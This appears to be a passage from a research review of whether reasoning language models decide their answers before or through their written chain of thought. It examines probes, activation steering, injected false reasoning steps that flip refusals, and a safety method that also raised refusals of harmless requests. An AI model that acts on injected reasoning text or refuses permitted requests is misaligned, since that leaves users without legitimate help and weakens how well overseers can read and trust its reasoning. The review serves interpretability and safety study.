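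Cox and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The AUROC before reasoning was above 0.9 for anachronisms, but steering along the direction flipped hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on the reasoning they write out. If so, the answer could be read before it was decided. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the steering may have failed. *Therefore I am. I Think* left the same model out of its steering tests on the grounds that its architecture, which sends each token through only some of the network, requires a different technique.

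### From readable early to decided early

The best case for early decisions combines probes with experiments that remove the reasoning, cut it short, or steer the model. On anachronisms, the direction predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, including their mistakes, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 14% of the sampled answers. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 usually gave its eventual answer when forced to respond at the start, and stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly. Steering along some of these early directions can also influence the outcome. If a model can give the same answer without the reasoning, and steering along the direction that predicts the answer can change it, the simplest explanation is that the model had the answer before it began reasoning.

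A probe that predicts the outcome early may only be forecasting what the reasoning will conclude. Suppose a model has to say whether ten numbers add up to more than 500, and always adds them one at a time in its reasoning. A probe that picks up the rough size of the numbers will predict most of the answers before the addition begins, including some wrong ones if the model tends to make mistakes with long numbers. But the model has no answer until it has done the sum, and changing a line of the working would change the answer.

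A probe can have a high average score even if the reasoning determines the answer for some prompts, because most prompts may be clear-cut. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and the model's final answer is yes for half of them. For 900 prompts, the outcome is fixed at the start and the probe separates yes from no perfectly. For the other 100, split evenly between yes and no, the reasoning determines the answer, and the probe gives scores in the middle that carry no information about it.

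In 81% of the yes-and-no pairs that AUROC compares, both prompts are clear-cut, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 18%, one is clear-cut and the other open, and the ranking is still correct because a clear yes scores above the middle and a clear no below it. In the remaining 1%, both are open and the probe is right half the time:

AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995

The AUROC can therefore be nearly perfect even when the reasoning settles one answer in ten. If u is the share of open prompts, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 1 − u²/2. If the probe is instead overconfident and gives open prompts scores that are random but as extreme as those of other prompts, the AUROC is 1 − u/2.

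| Share of answers the reasoning settles | AUROC if open prompts score in the middle | AUROC if open prompts get random extreme scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

So an AUROC of 0.9, which sounds like strong evidence of early decisions, could occur even if the reasoning settled 45% of the answers.

Something like this seems to have happened in the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning of the five models, its accuracy rising from 65% when it answered immediately to 90% with reasoning. Since the task was yes-or-no, at least 24% of its answers must have differed between the two conditions, though reasoning may not account for all of that because the prompts also differed slightly. The probe's AUROC before reasoning was still 0.88 for this model, the highest of the five.

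The text can also still influence an outcome that is readable early. In the Anachronisms task, probes were nearly perfect and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach their answers, but misleading reasoning overturned 52 to 78% of those answers, more than in any other task. The models seem to have started with a strong leaning that the text could still reverse. Much of that text therefore meets the definition used for load-bearing reasoning.

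Poor probe performance also does not show that the outcome is still undecided. The probes performed worst on the logic task, yet an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of the sampled answers there. A linear probe at one token can miss an answer that the model is able to produce, as the single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1 did.

A more informative analysis would exclude the clear-cut prompts. The researcher could generate several responses to each prompt, keep only the prompts that get both yes and no answers, and test whether the early score predicts each response's answer. The activation at a prompt's last token is the same for every response, so it can't predict which answer a particular response will reach. The differences between responses come from the tokens the model samples afterwards.

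When the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, repeated sampling can't distinguish an early decision from reasoning that reliably reaches that answer. Steering only the last prompt token would test the early activation better than steering throughout. If that activation determines the answer, steering at that token alone should flip it. Even then, the steering could have changed the model's first sentence, which changed the next one, and so on to the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues found that refusal steering weakened when they held the reasoning fixed, which gives some reason to expect this.

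## Changing the reasoning text and watching the trace

If an answer depends on the written reasoning, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. A researcher can test this by keeping the question fixed, altering one step of the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. Tracing a concept through both versions might also show how the altered step affected the answer.

### The Concept Walk experiment

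Li and colleagues ran this combined experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without written reasoning. The model played a music assistant that makes playlists. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote pairs of safe and unsafe requests in two categories, Harm and Hate. The researchers then discarded every request where Qwen's own leaning, to answer or refuse, disagreed with the label:

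| Category | Pairs written | Unsafe requests kept | Safe requests kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 2,911 | 181 | 290 |
| Hate | 4,819 | 256 | 462 |

The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the remaining counts would fit the test sets alone, which had 292 Harm pairs and 484 Hate pairs. If the researchers filtered only those sets, they removed very few safe requests and 38 to 47% of the unsafe ones.

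After this filtering, Qwen leaned toward refusing every unsafe request and answering every safe one. Harmfulness and refusal therefore go together throughout the sample, so the traces can't show which one the direction follows. The researchers had derived the direction from prompts with reasoning switched off and selected it for its effect on refusal.

The experiment had five steps:

1. Qwen reasoned about a request and gave its response.
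2. The researchers replaced a step near the middle of the reasoning with a fluent but false one, or inserted a false one there. For safe requests, the false step was a claim such as "This is a violative request. Therefore, I should not answer."
3. Qwen wrote the rest of the reasoning and a new response.
4. The researchers called the case "hard" if the decision changed and "easy" if it didn't.
5. They averaged the activations within each step and plotted the cosine with the safety direction for both versions.

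In hard cases, the false step shifted the safety score for several steps, often well beyond the point of injection, while in easy cases the score moved briefly and then returned to its original path. Li and colleagues interpret the lasting shifts as a sign that the reasoning was part of the computation behind the decision, and the brief ones as a sign that it mostly was not.

Two harmless requests illustrate the difference. One was for classic rock recommendations. Qwen's reasoning was comparing Queen and Led Zeppelin when the false claim appeared at step 8. Qwen then wrote that the "initial instruction" was not to answer and that it had to comply. It refused the request, and the safety score stayed shifted.

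The other request was for a bar-crawl playlist. After the same kind of claim, Qwen generated reasoning about whether the request broke any policy, described playlists as a common request and continued. The safety score soon returned to its earlier path.

### Why a lasting shift is hard to interpret

The researchers sorted the cases by outcome before comparing the traces. When a safe request counts as hard, the model has switched from answering to refusing. Because the direction controls refusal, one would expect a lasting rise in these cases, whatever caused the refusal.

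The text also differs between the two groups. In the classic rock example, Qwen kept writing about guidelines and not answering, while in the bar-crawl example it went back to music. Imagine a score that depends only on the words in the current step, giving 0.4 to any step about violations or refusal and 0.1 to any step about music:

| Step | Original reasoning | Easy case | Hard case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
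| 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 (false claim) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This score shifts briefly in the easy case and stays shifted in the hard case, even though it contains only information that a reader could get from the text. A text-only baseline would show how much of the real pattern the text alone could explain.

Li and colleagues didn't inject a neutral sentence as a control, so some of the shift may come from interrupting the reasoning at all. Three other injections would help to separate the possible causes:

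- "Most playlists have between 10 and 30 songs" would show the effect of an interruption.
- "The user asked for jazz" would show the effect of a false claim that has nothing to do with safety.
- "This request doesn't violate any policy, so I can answer" would show the effect of safety vocabulary without the call to refuse.

If the last sentence raised the score as much as the original false claim did, the direction would probably be responding to the topic of policy violations.

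The procedure also compares only one original response with one regenerated response. Because the model samples its text at random, a borderline request might get a different decision even without an injection. Regenerating several times from the same point, with and without the false step, would show how often that happens. The plots show the range from the lowest score to the highest, without significance tests, so the reliability of the difference between easy and hard cases is hard to judge.

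A deeper problem with calling the easy cases decorative is that the written reasoning may be what kept the decision the same. In the bar-crawl example, Qwen checked the false claim in writing and rejected it for a good reason, as sound reasoning should. A researcher could test whether this check mattered by deleting it and seeing whether the model then refuses. The classic rock case is also an odd example of faithful reasoning, because Qwen seems to have obeyed the injected sentence as an instruction instead of judging the request to be unsafe.

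Besides the doubts about their direction and the small number of unsafe requests, Li and colleagues acknowledge that sorting cases by whether the decision changed doesn't guarantee that the reasoning in hard cases is complete or faithful. They studied one model and recommend varying the timing and strength of the injected step.

Even so, they claim that the method gives practitioners a reliable signal of when to trust a chain of thought. Supporting that claim would require testing predictions on new cases. A researcher could use only the first two or three steps after the injection to predict whether the decision will change, and check whether predictions are more accurate from the trace than from the text.

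### When errors spread to the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested false steps at a much larger scale but did not trace a concept. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its reasoning. In an arithmetic problem, for example, buying 3 more apples might become buying 7 more. They then deleted everything after the changed step and had the model continue.

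The main model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, produced 21,238 usable continuations on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). An error counted as propagated if the model followed the false step to a wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Errors that propagated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
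| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the benchmark was for Gemma, the more often the changed text affected its answer. But the researchers had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and verbal claims in the others, so the type of change might have caused the pattern. They therefore tried both types on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks:

| Type of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
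| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both verbal and numerical changes propagated more often on the harder task. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of change. In multistep arithmetic, though, numerical changes propagated more than three times as often as verbal ones. A false verbal claim may be easier to skip than a false number, which gets into the calculation.

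The rates within MMLU are better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because all its questions have four options and received the same kinds of change. They ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The BBH figure is probably too high. On a random sample of BBH continuations, two human annotators agreed on a propagation rate of 24%, compared with 44% under the study's labels. Their rate was still higher than for MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%).

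When an error didn't propagate, the model had either corrected it openly or carried on as if it weren't there. This distinction matters for Li and colleagues' easy cases, but it is very hard to measure. An AI judge classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations as "ignored", depending on how its instructions were worded. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the model used its reasoning.

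The results also depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks, propagated errors in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases. In a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the rates were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning taught this model to check its work. However, they changed steps that it wrote after it had finished thinking, so if that thinking remained in the context, the model could have taken the answer from there.

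The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before, at and just after the changed step to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. Accuracy was initially 99.9%, but the labels came partly from keywords such as "wait" and "actually", which sometimes appeared in the researchers' own changes, so a probe could score well by recognising the kind of change. When an AI judge relabelled the cases, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%, about 8 points above always guessing the most common label. Comparing traces for hard and easy cases carries a similar risk, because the outcome may be correlated with features of the text.

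Steering along a probe direction didn't reliably change what Gemma did with an error. When Gemma had originally ignored the false step, none of 726 steered continuations reached a wrong answer. When it had followed the false step, it still did so about as often as it did when steered along a random direction. Combining eight directions at the highest strength changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the error had originally propagated. This is another case where a probe could detect something but steering along its direction didn't reliably change the model's behavior. However, the steering vectors had a length of at most 10, and it is unclear how large that was relative to the activations.

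### Does refusal depend on the reasoning?

Two studies of refusal seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) argues that current models make little use of their reasoning when deciding whether to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning causally influences refusal. Both studies include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the apparent disagreement.

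Ri and colleagues predicted refusal from the activation at the first reasoning token, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 across four models. The token's identity was a much weaker predictor, which shows that the activation contained information beyond which token it was. But the request itself might also predict refusal well, and this control doesn't test that.

They then measured how far apart the activations for eventual refusals and eventual compliance were throughout the reasoning:

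J = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / s²

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for the two groups, and s² is the total variance within them. In every model, J was high at the start, fell during the reasoning and rose again at the end.

The dip could come from greater variance within the groups, even if the model still represents its decision. If the group averages are 6 apart and the variance within the groups is 12, J is 3. If the variance rises to 72 because the reasoning texts cover many subjects, J falls to 0.5, although the averages are still 6 apart. A trace along the line between them would show the same separation, with more noise.

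To test how much the reasoning mattered, Ri and colleagues generated eight reasoning texts for each request, cut each off at various points and sampled eight final responses from each prefix. If a fraction q of those responses are refusals, their variation is

4q(1 − q)

The measure is 0 when every response makes the same decision and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, the average would be 0.19 if each prefix led to one decision 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that the rest of the reasoning mostly completes what the opening began.

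However, this measure can't tell whether the opening itself made a difference. Consider three requests, each with four reasoning texts:

| Request | Refusal rate after each text | Average variation given the text | Variation over all responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refused | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Decided by the reasoning | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Still undecided after the reasoning | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 |

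Ri and colleagues report the variation given the reasoning text, which is 0 both when the reasoning is irrelevant and when it fully determines the result. Telling these cases apart also requires the variation over all responses.

Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and sampled five responses from each text. They scored each response's compliance from 0 to 1 and measured how much the scores for each prompt varied. For many prompts, the scores varied much less when the reasoning was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the reasoning reduced the average standard deviation to 0.003, so the text almost completely determined the compliance score.

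Part of any reduction comes from comparing 5 scores with 25, because small samples tend to show less spread. If responses split evenly at random and the reasoning had no effect, the standard deviation would still fall from about 0.49 to 0.43. That drop is far too small to explain prompts where the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to nearly 0. For a given prompt, the groups of responses differ only in their reasoning text, so this is good evidence that the text causes the difference. But the last sentences of the reasoning may just state a decision, and the comparison doesn't show which earlier sentences led to it.

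The researchers kept progressively longer openings of the model's reasoning and had it rewrite the rest ten times. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first few sentences often settled the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B it was settled more gradually. One prompt asked for instructions on committing identity theft. When Llama's reasoning began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", it refused in all 15 attempts. When it began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98. The same openings had similar effects on a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

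These sentences came from the model's own reasoning, so using them avoids inserting text that the model would never write. They also mention the same crime, and differ mainly in whether the model treats the question as someone else's or as its own. A trace for danger might look almost the same in both cases even though the outcomes were opposite.

### How the choice of prompts affects the answer

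Much of the disagreement about refusal may come from the choice of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless. For their sentence-by-sentence experiment, they selected prompts whose outcome varied a lot across reasoning texts but hardly at all once the text was fixed, and sampled 32 for each model. These are the requests that the table above describes as decided by the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows where the decision forms when the reasoning affects the outcome, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

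Ri and colleagues averaged over large benchmarks of harmful and harmless requests. Like a high AUROC, such an average can hide a minority of requests where the reasoning determines whether the model complies. The same model can also behave very differently depending on the benchmark. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests in Ri and colleagues' study, which left out easier benchmarks, but Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it as tending to refuse the harmful requests in theirs.

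The studies also differ in what the model does after its reasoning is cut. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish reasoning after each cut. Ri and colleagues describe sampling final responses from the shortened reasoning. If their model responded immediately, the missing reasoning had no chance to change its decision, so the low variation doesn't show that this reasoning couldn't affect the decision.

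Reasoning can also influence decisions without improving them. Ri and colleagues found that turning reasoning on changed the majority decision for up to 30% of requests, but no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Their tests of safety methods showed the same pattern. One method, which inserts safety reminders into the reasoning, reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 32.5% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 44.9%. The inserted text clearly influenced the model's decisions but didn't help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The same method had much smaller effects in Qwen3-8B.

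Natural changes of stance within the reasoning had less influence. The researchers used three AI models to label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, compliance or neither. A change of stance appeared in 15 to 34% of reasoning texts. For each change, they sampled 100 responses from just before it and 100 from just after it.

About three quarters of the changes came when the outcome was already locked, meaning at least 95% of responses made the same decision. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect, but with 100 responses on each side, a shift in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually go undetected. The changes that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

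Most reasoning about whether to refuse therefore seems to have little effect on a typical benchmark request, but its wording can decide the outcome for some borderline ones. Jia and Mu found a similar pattern within MMLU, where the text mattered more on questions closer to the limits of what the model could answer.

### When the model has to work something out

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires more reasoning because the model has to infer its opponent's strategy. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

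After each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked the model which of five strategies its opponent was using and what it would do itself. They recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. These are forced answers, so they differ from a concept trace, but they also show how the model's state changes as it writes. The averages before and after the reasoning were:

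| Opponent | Opponent identified correctly | Probability of the best action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects once | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Copies the model's previous move | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning greatly changed the model's likely action in every row. Against the opponent that copied its moves, reasoning made the model play worse. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning.

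The model's identification of the opponent typically settled between 29% and 88% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the opponent, while its action settled at about 98%. Changes in the identification also tended to come before changes in the action. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret this order as belief guiding action. It could also come from the way the model writes, since the model usually reviews the history and identifies the opponent before it compares the payoffs. A researcher could test the causal claim by replacing the sentence that identifies the opponent and letting the model continue.

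They removed sentences one at a time and measured how each removal changed the model's predictions of the sentences that originally followed. They didn't have the model write new sentences and then measure its decision. In the round they examined in detail, removing the sentence that noted the opponent's consistent cooperation affected the model's predictions of later sentences about who the opponent was.

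In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered models' activations toward emotions while the models made economic and moral choices. Steering toward fear, for example, made Qwen3-4B less willing to gamble. The steering shifted choices more when the models reasoned first, which suggests that written reasoning can amplify a change in the activations. But they steered at every token, including those of the answer, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came through the reasoning text.

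Steering only during the reasoning would come closer to answering that question, but after the steering stops, the model can still use the steered activations of earlier tokens through attention. To rule this out, the researcher would have to save the steered text and run it through the model again without steering. If the choice still changed, the text alone would be enough to change it.

### Comparing changes in the trace with changes in the outcome

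When a researcher changes the reasoning and records both the trace and the outcome, there are four possible results:

| | The outcome changes | The outcome stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The trace changes** | The text affects both. The concept may carry the effect to the outcome, or merely accompany it. | The model represents the concept without changing its decision, perhaps because it has rejected the new claim. |
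| **The trace stays the same** | The text affects the outcome by another route, or the direction misses the relevant change. | The change has no visible effect. It may be irrelevant, or too weak to matter. |

Li and colleagues' hard cases belong in the top left. Their easy cases start in the top right and move toward the bottom right as the trace returns to its original path. The stance changes that Ri and colleagues studied would probably also fall in the top right if someone traced a safety concept through them, because the stance in the text changes while the decision stays the same. The two openings about identity theft might fall in the bottom left.

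The decision depends on the reasoning text if changing the text changes the decision, even if the trace stays flat. A large change in the trace doesn't show this dependence if the decision stays the same. The trace helps with the narrower question of whether this concept is part of how the text affects the decision.

Both changes need to be compared with the normal variation between continuations of the same text. A researcher could sample 20 continuations from the original text and 20 from the altered text, then compare the average traces and the refusal rates. If refusals rise from 2 in 20 to 14 in 20, the injection almost certainly had an effect, whereas a single changed response could easily be chance. Averaging the traces over all 20 continuations from each text, without first sorting them by outcome, avoids building a difference into the comparison.

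### The mediation test

The top-left result leaves open whether the change in the concept caused the change in the outcome. A mediation test can examine this by altering the text while preventing the concept score from changing. If p is the score in the original run and h is an activation in the altered run, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + (p − h · v̂)v̂

In the toy example, the danger direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the altered activation is (4, 5, 2), its score is 6.4. To restore an original score of 1.4, the researcher subtracts 5 times the direction, which is (3, 4, 0), and gets (1, 1, 2). The part of the activation perpendicular to the direction stays the same.

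A full experiment would compare four conditions, here with invented refusal rates for a harmless request:

| Reasoning text | Danger score | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Left alone | 10% |
| With the false claim | Left alone | 70% |
| With the false claim | Held at its original values | 25% |
| Original | Raised to the values from the altered run | 50% |

The false claim raises refusals by 60 points, and holding the score at its original values removes 45 of them, so about 75% of the effect depends on the change along this direction. The last row tests whether raising the score without the false claim is enough to cause refusals.

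Once the texts diverge, there is no exact original score for each new token. The researcher could instead use the average score from many unaltered continuations at the same number of steps after the injection. The researcher would also need to hold the score at later layers, because those layers could otherwise rebuild the concept from other information.

The result also depends on whether the model writes new reasoning while the danger score is held. If it does, the intervention may change the reasoning, which may then change the decision. Keeping the altered text fixed and sampling only the response prevents this. But if that text already contains "I must refuse", the model may refuse whatever the danger score is. Running both versions would show whether the concept affects the response directly or mainly through the new reasoning.

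If the direction was chosen for its control over refusal, holding its score down may prevent refusals whatever their cause, so the refusal rate could fall even if the false claim had worked by another route. One control is to cause refusals differently, for example with a system prompt that tells the model to decline all playlist requests, and hold the same score down. If those refusals also disappear, the direction controls refusal in general, and the test provides little evidence about danger. Moving the activations by the same amounts along random directions would show whether the intervention merely disrupts the model.

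None of the experiments in this section includes a mediation test of this kind. Jia and Mu list direct edits to the residual stream among the next steps, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose removing concepts from the activations at the point where the model's belief settles. The refusal steering by Yang, Meier and colleagues is a partial version of this test, since they changed the activations while keeping the text fixed.
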